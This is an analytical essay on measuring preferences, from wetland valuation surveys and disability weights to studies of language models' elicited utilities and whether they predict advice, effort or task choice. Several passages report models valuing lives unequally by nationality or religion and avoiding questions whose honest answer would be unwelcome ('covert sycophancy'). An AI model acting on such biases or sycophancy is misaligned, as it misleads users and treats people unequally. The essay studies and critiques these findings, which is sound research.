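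The exchange rate doesn't depend on the overall level of noise. If we double the noise everywhere, the intercept gap and the slope both halve, and their ratio stays the same. Economists rely on this when they divide one fitted number by another to calculate what people will pay for a hectare of marsh. But the noise cancels only if it affects both fitted numbers equally. Suppose a model's true slope is 1, but its comparisons between numbers of people have twice as much noise as its comparisons between countries. The fitted slope is then 0.5 while the intercept gap stays at 1.15, and the rate rises from 3.2 to 10.

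### Ten Americans for one Japanese person

Mazeika and colleagues used this method to conclude that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. They add that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and that only a large-scale analysis reveals them.

In their defence, they say the logarithmic curves often fit very well, and that they left out any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. Mazeika added in the online discussion that nothing in the method forced the utilities to follow a logarithm. The first step gives each outcome its own number, assuming nothing about how the numbers relate, so a smooth curve at the second step is evidence that the model responds to quantity in an orderly way.

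The critic who reran the code found that, at the first step, the fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika replied that noisy data can swap neighbouring amounts, and that the amounts were often all in the right order when the team compared every pair. Small swaps like these probably do little to distort a curve drawn through many points.

A good fit doesn't establish the size of the exchange rate, though. The error threshold limits how far the points can lie from the curve, but it sets no minimum for the slope. If a model ignored numbers completely, its utilities would lie along a flat line, the error would be close to zero, and the good would stay in the analysis. The threshold therefore keeps the goods whose exchange rates we should trust least. The curves the team chose to display are also for years of healthy life given to various individuals, so they don't show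 how well the method worked for lives in different countries.

With a shared slope, a rate of ten to one means that moving from an American to a Japanese person adds exactly as much utility as saving ten times as many people. If that amount is 1.15 and the noise is set to 1 as before, the model picks one Japanese person over one American 87% of the time, and it also picks ten Americans over one American only 87% of the time. Anyone who values lives at all should pick the ten almost every time, so an exchange rate like this comes as much from a weak response to numbers as from a preference between countries. If the model picked the ten 98% of the time and its lean towards Japan stayed the same, the slope would be 0.89 and the rate would fall to 3.6 to one.

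The rate can also change with the number of lives. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for Americans but 0.4 for Japanese people, with the same intercept gap. One Japanese life is then worth 10 American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives are worth only about 2,500 American lives, or 2.5 each. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single rate, which is reasonable if the slopes are similar. If the slopes differ, a rate such as ten to one holds only for a particular number of lives.

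Even with equal slopes, we should be careful about calling the ten-to-one ratio the relative value of a life. Saving a 101st person adds b ln(1.01) to the utility of saving 100, whichever country they all come from. So when the groups are the same size, an extra American adds exactly as much utility as an extra Japanese person. The two countries' curves differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on how many people are saved.

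The direction of the preference is more certain than its size, because a higher intercept favours Japan whatever the slope. But both depend on one wording of the question, and preferences were much weaker in the version of the terminal-illness question that stated who would die.

### Disability weights and the comparison with death

One way to get real weights is to add questions about ratios, such as how many times worse it would be to lose an arm than a leg. A statistician writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as Jonas suggests this, arguing that two-option questions can't properly measure the scale of preferences, though he expects people to find ratio questions harder. The anchored prices for wine and keyboards are another reason for caution, since people may give numbers that are consistent with each other but start from an arbitrary one.

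The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm done by different diseases and injuries, used a choice question instead. It multiplies the years people live with a health condition by a disability weight, then adds the years people lose by dying early. A weight of 0 means full health and 1 means a loss equivalent to death. If a million people live for a year with a condition weighted 0.03, that counts as much as 30,000 lost years of life.

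For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed 30,230 people, some at home in five countries and the rest online (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Most questions described two hypothetical people in plain words, and respondents said which one was healthier. The team fitted a score for each of the 220 conditions from 379,492 answers, using probit regression, which is Thurstone's model with the same noise on every option.

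These scores had an arbitrary zero and unit, so they could show that people judged severe multiple sclerosis to be worse than mild anaemia, but not how either compared with death. The team therefore asked some of the online participants a different kind of question about 30 of the conditions. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) repeated this question in Europe and describe it in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. Respondents chose which of two health programmes had produced the greater health benefit. One had prevented 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness, and the other had prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a condition that would last for life. If respondents are evenly split when the second programme helps 5,000 people, 5,000 cases count as much as 1,000 deaths, and the weight is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2.

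Salomon and colleagues used the 30 conditions to fit a line relating the scores to the logit of the weights, ln(w / (1 − w)), then used that line to calculate the other weights. Suppose the line is logit(w) = −2 + s, where s is a condition's score for severity. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 then become weights of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50. The extra questions fix the scale's zero and unit, which the comparisons had left open. But equal steps in score become unequal steps in weight because the team assumed a logit relationship, based on earlier research.

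The final weights ran from below 0.01 for conditions such as mild anaemia to 0.76 for acute schizophrenia. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. This is good evidence that people in different cultures put conditions in a similar order with similar spacing. But people in a country who thought every condition was twice as close to death could give the same answers about who is healthier, so the correlations aren't evidence that people in different cultures agree about how bad the conditions are.

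### Objections to the anchoring questions

Much therefore depends on the comparison with death, which Haagsma and colleagues found worked badly in surveys of the general public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. When the number of people the second programme would help rose from 1,500 to 10,000, the share who chose it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated and 19 points among the most educated. Answers also varied little between mild and severe conditions. Haagsma and colleagues think many people may have answered at random.

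Random answers flatten the curve of choice rates against the number helped, but they don't by themselves bias the weight, because the curve still crosses 50% at the same place. However, a general bias towards one programme moves the crossing point further when the curve is flatter. If the choice rate rises steadily with the logarithm of the number helped, a bias of five percentage points changes the weight by a factor of about 2.2 for the least educated group and 1.6 for the most educated. The slope problem in the exchange rates between lives has the same cause.

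Haagsma and colleagues report that the original study's participants responded more strongly to numbers and severity. But those participants had volunteered for an online survey, and 93% of the online sample had higher education. The household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States didn't include the question, so their respondents influenced the order and spacing of the conditions but not how the conditions compared with death.

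Later studies have reused this anchor. Haagsma and colleagues abandoned their own answers and rescaled their scores to match the 2010 weights, acknowledging that their results contain no new information about trade-offs between illness and death. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* did the same with the 2013 weights. Part of any agreement between these studies and the original about how severe a condition is comes from the rescaling.

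The questions also covered a limited range. In the European version, the second programme never helped more than 10,000 people, which corresponds to a weight of 0.1. Yet 58 of the 220 weights from 2010 are below 0.05, where more than 20,000 cases would equal 1,000 deaths. Weights this small depend heavily on the shape of the logit curve. They also changed most from the previous set, which came from other methods and different respondents. The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to about 0.01, so a year of it counts less than a tenth as much.

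The two kinds of question may not measure the same thing either. In both surveys, profound intellectual disability got a lower weight than chronic back pain. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that people may not regard some disabilities as illnesses, and so don't call people with those disabilities less healthy. The number might then be a fair measure of what people mean by "healthier" but a poor guide to which condition a health service should try hardest to prevent.

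Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues re-estimated the weights for the 2013 edition and concluded that they are also sensitive to details in how a condition is described. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury at the neck rose from 0.369 to 0.589. In the European study, most conditions with unchanged descriptions got weights close to those from 2010, but profound hearing loss, which had a new description, rose from 0.031 to 0.235.

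These are serious problems, but researchers could find them because the anchor was a separate question with its own answers. The exchange rates between lives use the fitted curve in place of an anchor, so there are no separate answers to examine.

### Which claims survive a change of scale

Some claims about fitted utilities stay true when we change the scale and others don't, as the invariance test predicts:

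| Claim | Changes it survives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ranks saving one Japanese person above saving one American | Any increasing function | An order |
| GPT-4o ranks saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person as equal | Any increasing function | An order that includes this tie |
| The gap between two outcomes is twice the gap between two others | A new zero or unit | An interval scale |
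| Saving one Japanese person has ten times the utility of saving one American | A new unit only | A ratio scale |
| One model's gap is twice another's, so it cares twice as much | None, if each model's unit can change separately | The same unit for both models |
| A condition weighted 0.4 is twice as bad as one weighted 0.2 | A new unit, though the anchor allows none | A correct anchor at full health and death |

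The second and fourth claims are easy to confuse, and a headline about the value of a life could mean either. In the invented example, saving one American has a utility of 0 and saving one Japanese person has a utility of 1.15, so the ratio of the second to the first is undefined. If we add 10 to every utility, the ratio becomes about 1.1. We get the figure of ten only by counting how many Americans must be saved to match the utility of saving one Japanese person.

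That makes the exchange rate meaningful, since a tie remains a tie on any scale, but the rate could still be wrong because the tie is calculated from a formula. A researcher could test for the tie directly by offering GPT-4o one Japanese life against two, five, ten and twenty American lives, in both orders, and finding where its answers cross 50%. This test needs neither a logarithm nor a common level of noise. If GPT-4o chose two American lives over one Japanese life, the published rate would be wrong for choices involving so few lives, however well the curves fitted.

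## Whether elicited rankings predict other behaviour

Suppose the wetland wins the council's survey, and the council then asks residents to donate money or spend a Saturday planting reeds. We would expect people who chose the wetland to be more willing to help than people who chose the cathedral. If they aren't, their answers may still have been sincere, but the council learned less from the survey than it thought. Economists have compared survey answers with real behaviour for decades, and researchers have recently begun to do the same with language models.

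### What people pay when the money is real

The usual method is to ask some people what they would pay for something, ask others to actually pay for it, and compare the amounts. People generally say they would pay more than they do, a gap that economists call hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 valuation studies, found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two.

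Two earlier meta-analyses, each covering just under 30 studies, gave very different figures for how much people overstated their payments. In one, the average factor was about three. In the other, the median was only 1.35, but a few studies had very large factors. A few extreme results can produce this kind of difference between an average and a median. If five studies find factors of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, the median is 1.35 and the average is 3.1.

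Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed more than 500 articles and analysed 131 studies. They found that the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay depended on how researchers ran the survey. It shrank when researchers warned people about the tendency to overstate, convinced them that their answers would have consequences, or asked afterwards how certain they were. So the council can't correct its own survey by halving every amount.

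People can overstate what they would pay and still rank the options correctly. If a resident says she would pay $40 for the marsh and $20 for the roof but pays $20 and $10, her survey answers have the right order and even the right ratio. But if she says $40 and $30, because offering money for wildlife made her feel generous, and then pays $13 for the marsh and $22 for the roof, her answers are in the wrong order as well as being too high. We can't tell from a pooled factor which of these cases is more common.

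Real payments are an imperfect standard too. Researchers can compare stated and real payments only for things they can sell or collect money for, which excludes most of the goods contingent valuation was designed for. Using real money also may not lead people to form a settled price if they don't already have one, like the students whose prices followed their social security numbers.

### Predicting health choices

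Health researchers often use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options described by a few attributes, such as a vaccine's effectiveness and the distance to the clinic. They fit a random utility model to the choices and use it to predict what people will do. *Location, location, location*, which used this method to ask young adults in the UK about COVID-19 vaccination, describes the method's external validity as robust and cites its accurate predictions of medical treatment and vaccination.

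In *How Well Do Discrete Choice Experiments Predict Health Choices?* (2018), Matthew Quaife and colleagues found only eight studies that compared the experiments' predictions with real choices, and could pool the results of six. The experiments correctly predicted the decisions of 88% of the people who chose the treatment or service, but only 34% of those who didn't.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 people will get a vaccine. With those rates, the experiment would correctly predict vaccination for 440 of them, but it would also predict it for 330 of the 500 who won't get the vaccine. Only 57% of its 770 positive predictions would be right, compared with 50% if we picked people at random. Its negative predictions would be right 74% of the time.

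Forced choices make it harder to predict who will do nothing. *The impact of health vs. non-health goals on individuals' lifestyle program choices* describes an experiment in which people had to choose between two lifestyle programmes, so that every question would produce an answer. The researchers acknowledge that an opt-out would suit a study of demand better, because people can decline both programmes in real life. The results may show which programme a person would join if she joined one, but not whether she would join either.

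### Prizes that a model ranks highly

People usually work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between outcomes of four types. Three types involved saving lives: those of people of a particular religion, people from a particular country, and animals of a particular species. The fourth was political policies.

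Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstone's model to the answers and tested it on held-out pairs. It predicted 94.4% of these correctly on average, and at least 88.9% for every language model and type of outcome. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain-language account of the experiment, the rankings were mostly sensible but included some disturbing preferences, such as valuing atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

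Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version used an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces in both orders, without being told which outcome was attached to each piece.

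The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

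The high-ranked prize didn't clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The effort instruction improved it in 25 of them, so the models could do better and the judges could recognise it. Larger gaps in utility between the prizes didn't reliably help either. The prize also had no clear effect when the models could reason before writing an essay. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% with a high-ranked prize, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none.

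The win rates exclude ties, which made up 54% of the comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked prizes. If we count each tie as half a win for each prize, the rate for high-ranked prizes falls to between 50% and 51%, and the top of the interval falls to about 52%. The experiment could therefore have missed a slight effect, but probably not a large one.

We can work out what a model that maximized expected utility should have done. Suppose it chooses its effort e to maximize

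p(e)·u − c(e)

where p(e) is its chance of winning, u is how much better winning the prize would be than losing, and c(e) is the cost of the effort. If effort costs nothing, the model should make its best effort for any prize it wants, however much it wants it. But the models did better when told to try hard, so they weren't already doing their best. If effort is costly, a larger u should lead to more effort, and the experiment found no sign of that.

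This argument assumes that the models knew how to improve their chances. The effort instruction made essays about 17 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer essays. A model that wanted to win but thought its usual length was best might have changed nothing.

The harmful prizes complicate the interpretation because they made the work worse, which shows that a prize can influence what a model writes. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and didn't include them in the rankings. If the models would have ranked these causes at the bottom, a preference could have affected effort here. The worse work could also come from a trained habit of giving less help to harmful projects.

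### Advice, refusals and test scores

Rankings seem to predict advice much better than effort. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), working at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked each of five unnamed frontier models to compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and also to rank 36 of them directly. The two orders had correlations of 0.91 or 0.92. The models could also sort the names alphabetically when asked, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so they weren't just choosing alphabetically.

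In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are impressive, but the new question is very close to the old one. If a resident tells us that she prefers the wetland, we would expect her to advise us to donate to it. The question about pairs also acknowledged that the decision was subjective. Slama and colleagues point out that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

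The models often refused to give donation advice, and did so more often for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Refusing a request is less like choosing between two names, so this is stronger evidence that the rankings predict something new. But a model might both rank an organisation low and refuse to advise on it because the organisation is controversial, even if the ranking had no effect on the refusal. Slama and colleagues caution that their correlations don't establish a cause.

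The models also answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they ranked highly, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. The effects were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

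Slama and colleagues found no significant effects in more complex tasks, where models could search the web and run programs. They compared only each model's five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked recipients, and say the test was too weak to detect small differences.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that preferences can affect behaviour even when a user asks a model to ignore them. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they asked the models to pick one of two activities completely at random for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, an activity's rating correlated at 0.82 with how often the model picked it.

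When Betley and colleagues let GPT-5.5 use the current time as a source of random numbers, the correlation was still 0.53. The model often checked the time before choosing which activity the number stood for. With a simulated coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Betley and colleagues couldn't rule out that the ratings partly reflect the model's estimate of what is best for the friends. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they used the most reasoning.

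They also ran an exploratory test of effort in which models tried to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed. The number of attempts correlated with how much a model said it liked the recipient, at 0.62 for Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With fewer than 20 recipients, a correlation of 0.42 could easily arise by chance, but the result for Opus suggests that Zhou and Ackerman's finding may not extend to kinds of effort, such as retrying, that don't require knowing what makes an essay good.

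### Choosing a task and doing it

In most of these studies, a model's choice between two options did not affect what it did next. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. This makes the question clearer, because choosing one task means doing it instead of the other. The paper defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose, which avoids any claim about what models feel.

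In one experiment, the models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They tended to choose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The models liked explaining concepts but avoided ethical judgments and recommendations. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types of question was usually large enough that it would choose the favourite 97% of the time. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, a tendency Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy.

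The third experiment used professional tasks from 44 occupations. The models tended to prefer technical and scientific work to real estate, although they agreed with each other less about tasks than about questions. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens, without warning the models.

These results show that models have regular preferences between tasks even when they have to do the task they choose. But the models chose a task and did it in the same answer, so the experiments don't test whether a ranking predicts any other behaviour. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether the models did their preferred tasks better. The models also couldn't decline both tasks, and several strongly tended to pick an option because of its position. The researchers estimated this effect separately and removed it from the scores.

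Wang and colleagues do connect choices with other behaviour in one part of the study. They let the models write about any topic, then used a language model to create questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every type of human-written question. What models write freely may therefore predict which questions they prefer to answer. However, the models also preferred well-written questions, and a question written by a language model may be better written than one from Quora, so the preference for leisure questions could partly be a preference for that style. A fairer comparison would use a language model to rewrite the human questions first.

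### What a missing effect can show

A roofer may vote for the wetland and then repair the cathedral as carefully as any other roof. He prefers the wetland, but his professional standards determine how well he works. Slama and colleagues suggest something similar for language models. Developers train them to be helpful, and that training may outweigh their preferences when they are working for a user. If so, the preferences could reappear where the training has less influence.

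Slama and colleagues offer another explanation, that the rankings reflect associations the models learned from text and have little influence on anything else. Zhou and Ackerman favour a similar interpretation. They conclude that the usual choice questions don't detect "desires" of the kind that motivate animals, so seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports this for the quality of essays and translations. It doesn't show that the same preferences have no effect when a model gives advice, and they acknowledge that preferences might influence behaviour in settings they didn't test.

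Generalizing from a success is just as risky. The rankings elicited from five models predict their donation advice almost perfectly but barely predict their accuracy on reading questions. The weights that models seem to give to different considerations can also change with the setting, according to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). Every model gave a lot of weight to environmental outcomes in single choices of the type psychologists use to measure concern for others. When the researchers instead estimated the weights from the models' moves in strategic games, the weights on environmental outcomes and on the other player's payoff were both much lower.

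Experiments have found that people's answers to these single choices are related to their behaviour in games. The new results show that we can't assume the same for models. They don't establish which set of weights is the real one, because a move in a game also depends on how well the model plans and what it expects the other player to do.

### Which behaviour each view predicts

If a preference is only a pattern of choice, the fitted utilities only need to predict more choices between the same options. Zhou and Ackerman's 94% accuracy on held-out pairs is then a success even though the essay experiment had a null result, since no one claimed that the utilities would predict good writing. But supporters of this view sometimes also say that a model acts to maximize its expected utility. That claim has implications for effort, and the essay experiment counts against it.

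If a model has no ranking for some pairs of options, its forced choices on those pairs should predict little about its later behaviour, while its other forced choices should still predict it. We could test this by first letting the model decline to choose, then checking whether its forced choices predict its behaviour better on the pairs it ranked than on the pairs it declined. Missing rankings are unlikely to explain Zhou and Ackerman's result, though, because their prizes came from the top and bottom thirds of each ranking, where a model is most likely to have a real preference.

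A preference that someone makes up on the spot should carry over when the new situation brings the same things to mind. The man who saw a heron might agree to plant reeds if the council asked him that afternoon, but not if it asked him in November. If he fills in the survey and volunteers on the same day, he may also just be trying to be consistent. In their work on language models, Slama and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring preferences and behaviour in separate conversations. People remember their answers, so the council would need to wait and ask in a different way.

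If respondents are answering a different question from the one researchers intended, their answers should predict behaviour that depends on the question they are answering. Zhou and Ackerman took many of their outcomes from the same kind of terminal-illness statements that a model could read as news. When they turned these statements into prizes, they described them as interventions a sponsor would fund. A model might rank one piece of news above another without caring more about funding that intervention. A researcher could test this by asking the models which interventions the sponsor should fund and choosing the prizes from that ranking. If the models then wrote better essays for the prizes they ranked highly, the original result would have come from the question used to measure their preferences.

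## Which checks tell meaningful comparisons from meaningless ones

The council can ask its question in several ways and see which answers change, even if it can't settle what a preference is. Residents who tick the wetland for different reasons should respond differently when the council adds a hectare, offers an opt-out or asks them to explain the question in their own words.

Health economists already use checks like these in discrete choice experiments. For *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, Johnson, Yang and Reed gave other researchers a program that runs up to six such checks, and received results for 55 data sets. Respondents most often failed the stability test, which repeats a question to see whether the answer changes. Only three data sets included a test of transitivity, and it found no failures. Most of the data sets allowed several checks even when nobody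 had planned for them, but Johnson and colleagues note that researchers rarely report the results.

The ten checks below go further than that program. Their order matters because an early failure can make later answers impossible to interpret. For example, if a resident thinks "restore the wetland" means draining it, we can't tell what her choice means when we offer her another hectare.

| Check | What failure shows | What passing leaves open |
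|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | The respondent has a different question in mind | Whether they have any view on it |
| Swapping order and format | Position or layout decides some answers | Whether another irrelevant rule decides them |
| A pair in which one option is plainly better | Carelessness, misunderstanding, or a value the researcher left out | Whether harder pairs have an answer |
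| Invented options | The method finds regular "preferences" between things that don't exist | Whether answers about real options express a ranking |
| An opt-out for half the sample | Forced answers hid ties, missing rankings or doubts | Whether some people picked a side anyway |
| A small improvement to one option | The options weren't equal, if the respondent noticed the improvement | Whether they were equal before or one was slightly better |
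| A graded change in quantity | Answers ignore amounts, so exchange rates are unreliable | How strongly the respondent should react to amounts |
| Rewordings with the same meaning | Answers depend on phrasing | Whether a stable habit produces them |
| Held-out choices and lotteries | The fitted utilities don't describe the respondent | What the utilities measure |
| A second behaviour | The answers may apply only to the survey | Whether the preference caused the behaviour |

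### Asking people what the question means

Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, set out to replace the NOAA panel's guidelines with more comprehensive ones. They recommend that a questionnaire explain the current situation, the proposed change and how it would come about. It should also collect evidence that people understand and believe all three. For most applications, they suggest holding at least four to six focus groups before the main survey, and more if the good is unfamiliar.

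The simplest way to check that people understand a comparison is to ask them to restate it. In the pilot for *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, participants explained the key concepts in their own words. Some had misunderstood true-positive and true-negative rates, so the researchers added training and a quiz. The council could likewise ask residents what will happen to the cathedral if the wetland is chosen.

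Other evidence is weaker. *Treatment preferences among Japanese patients and physicians* excluded people who rated their own understanding below six out of ten, but a respondent who has misread the form may still rate her understanding highly. *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments*, a review of health studies, found that researchers reported and used their measures of understanding inconsistently.

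Researchers can also ask people to think aloud while they choose, as *Rationalising the 'irrational'* did to look for violations of completeness and other axioms. This could identify the ornithologist, who might say, just before she ticks one of the projects, that she can't rank them.

A language model can restate a question by repeating its words, so we should ask about something the question implies but doesn't state. For the terminal-illness question, we could ask whether the Americans will die if the model picks the Pakistanis. If the model answers that they won't, or that the question doesn't specify this, we shouldn't treat its picks as choices about who lives.

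### Swapping the boxes and changing the format

Swapping the boxes shows whether position decides the answer, but researchers should expect even attentive people to change some answers. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 77% of 161 people made the same choice when a question came up again. The other 23% needn't have been careless. If each question had two options and everyone picked their favoured option 87% of the time, about 77% would give the same answer twice. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* also points out that an inconsistent answer to a repeated question doesn't violate random utility theory.

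In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much survey format affects language models' answers. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the response options and varied whether the model had to answer with a number or with the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of differences between countries. That threshold is small because a country's average smooths out disagreements among its people, while one step on a four-point scale is 0.33. Still, a researcher comparing a model with the people of several countries could match it to a different country just by reversing the options.

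In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each pair to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Switching between scales with four, five and six points significantly changed the results for five of the six cultural dimensions. Results changed for three dimensions when the models had to explain their reasoning first, for three when they rated letters one at a time instead of comparing them, and for three when they played a different role. The effect of role is less worrying than the others, because a career coach and a hiring manager could reasonably want different things from a letter.

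### When people choose the plainly worse option

If the council offers to restore either 40 or 20 hectares of the same marsh at the same cost, anyone who wants marsh restored should pick the 40. Researchers call the smaller area a dominated option. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, 3% to 8% of each group of students chose a dominated option.

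*Guidance or Misdirection?* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026) analysed a survey of 626 people with heart failure, who chose between two implanted devices and no device. In a training question, both devices carried risks and offered no benefit, yet 54% of people chose one of them. The researchers then told half of these people that the device wouldn't improve their daily activities and could kill them or cause complications, and asked them again. Of that half, 71% still chose a device.

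Inattention can't easily explain why so many people persisted after reading that. Genie and colleagues found that respondents tended to favour options labelled as devices more than the listed benefits and risks would predict. Some may have wanted to do something about their illness, or assumed that nobody would offer them a useless device. But in interviews before the survey, three of six people also chose a device in this question, and all three said it was a mistake. So the same answer can come from a mistake or from something the researcher left out of the description.

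The warning also affected later answers. People who received it became more likely to choose no device (18%, compared with 10% of those who didn't receive it), and their choices became about a quarter less consistent. The council should therefore put the pair with one plainly better option at the end of the form, where it can't influence the main question.

One such pair screens individuals poorly, because a person who answers by tossing a coin passes half the time. If careful residents answer wrongly 5% of the time, requiring four correct answers out of four keeps 81% of them and 6% of coin-tossers. Requiring at least three keeps 99% of careful residents but 31% of coin-tossers.

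*The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (Jonker, Roudijk and Maas) tested both kinds of question in four new surveys and found them unreliable for screening. In all but one scenario, the questions did considerably worse than a test based on root likelihood, which needs no extra questions. Root likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted model gives to a person's actual choices. If those probabilities are 90%, 80% and 60% for three choices, the person's score is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.76. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

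Root likelihood measures how regular the answers are, which isn't quite the same as whether the comparisons are meaningful. The resident who answers alphabetically could score close to 1, and the ornithologist could score as badly as a coin-tosser if she judges each pair separately.

### Invented options as a negative control

A negative control is a sample in which a laboratory test should find nothing. The council could similarly include a few invented projects, such as dredging the Vessing Cut and repainting the Brindlow Steps, and tell residents afterwards that these projects don't exist. Surveys already ask about fictitious laws to count made-up opinions. Here, the researcher would also fit utilities to the answers about the invented projects and calculate the same statistics as for the real ones.

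Suppose fitted utilities correctly predict 92% of held-out choices between real projects. If they predict 55% of those between invented projects, the respondent's answers about real projects depend on something that invented names lack. If they predict 85%, most of the apparent consistency requires no knowledge of the options.

Even then, the answers about real projects could express preferences. A resident may guess that the Brindlow Steps are old and choose them because she likes old buildings, much as people guessed what the Monetary Control Act did. Researchers can test for this by swapping the names, so that the council dredges the Brindlow Cut and repaints the Vessing Steps. She is responding to the type of project if she still chooses repainting the steps, and to the name if she now chooses dredging the Brindlow Cut.

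Researchers can also create a control by shuffling the labels on answers they already have. Ajayi and colleagues did this in their study of outcomes with seven levels of quality. They used the level to predict whether a model would choose an outcome, and scored the predictions by how often a trial in which the model chose it got a higher probability than a trial in which it didn't. The average score was 91.8%, which should be compared with the 66.4% they got after shuffling the levels, rather than the 50% that guessing would give. The shuffled score was above 50% because some of the competing statements were easier to beat than others.

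### Letting respondents opt out, then changing the options

Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison of lives in different countries, using the 11 countries from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates. GPT-4o rated its preference between each pair of countries on either a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one, or a five-point scale, which included "No preference". It favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

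They interpret this as GPT-4o valuing the lives equally, and argue that the hierarchy is largely a product of the forced format. But the forced answers still need explaining, since a model with no leaning would have no reason to favour some countries. "No preference" could mean that GPT-4o considers the lives equal, that it doesn't rank them, or that it learned in training to avoid such comparisons. We could test this by offering it ten lives in one country or one life in another. If it still answered "No preference", we could rule out an exact tie between single lives, provided it prefers saving ten people to saving one in the same country.

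Allowing models to opt out can also change conclusions about groups of models. Mahajan and colleagues measured how well 16 models' choices in dilemmas agreed with the values they endorsed. When the models had to choose in every question, more capable models showed no greater agreement (a correlation of −0.2). When they could give neutral answers about the values, the correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58. Both figures are imprecise because the study included so few models.

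People who opt out may be indifferent between the options or may not rank them, and adding a hectare of marsh can help tell which. Testing a wider range of sizes is more reliable, because if more marsh is always better, the marsh can equal the roof at only one size. The same series of sizes also gives an exchange rate directly.

### Rewordings, held-out choices and a second behaviour

Rewording checks need versions that mean the same thing. The council should ask people who aren't taking the survey to judge this beforehand, or it may later dismiss any inconvenient result as a change of meaning. Johnston and colleagues caution that an estimate can be valid even if it changes with the information or framing, because real purchases also depend on these. A resident has a good reason to change her answer when she learns that the marsh prevents floods, but not when "restore the wetland" becomes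 "carry out restoration of the wetland".

When some choices are held out to test a model, all the answers to a given pair should go in either the fitting data or the test data. Otherwise, the model can score well because it was fitted to answers to the same question. In the Ugandan study, predictions for a held-out question were within about six percentage points of the share who made each choice. *Community priorities for obesity prevention among low-income adults in Kuala Lumpur* reports small but statistically significant errors, and argues that they don't invalidate the findings because the aim was to learn which features matter most, not to predict answers. This is reasonable if the study only ranks the features. If it uses the fitted numbers as weights, they should predict choices between combinations of those features.

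Choices involving lotteries can show that a ranking is missing when choices between ordinary pairs may not, as with the ornithologist's choices between a combined project, the marsh, the roof and a coin toss.

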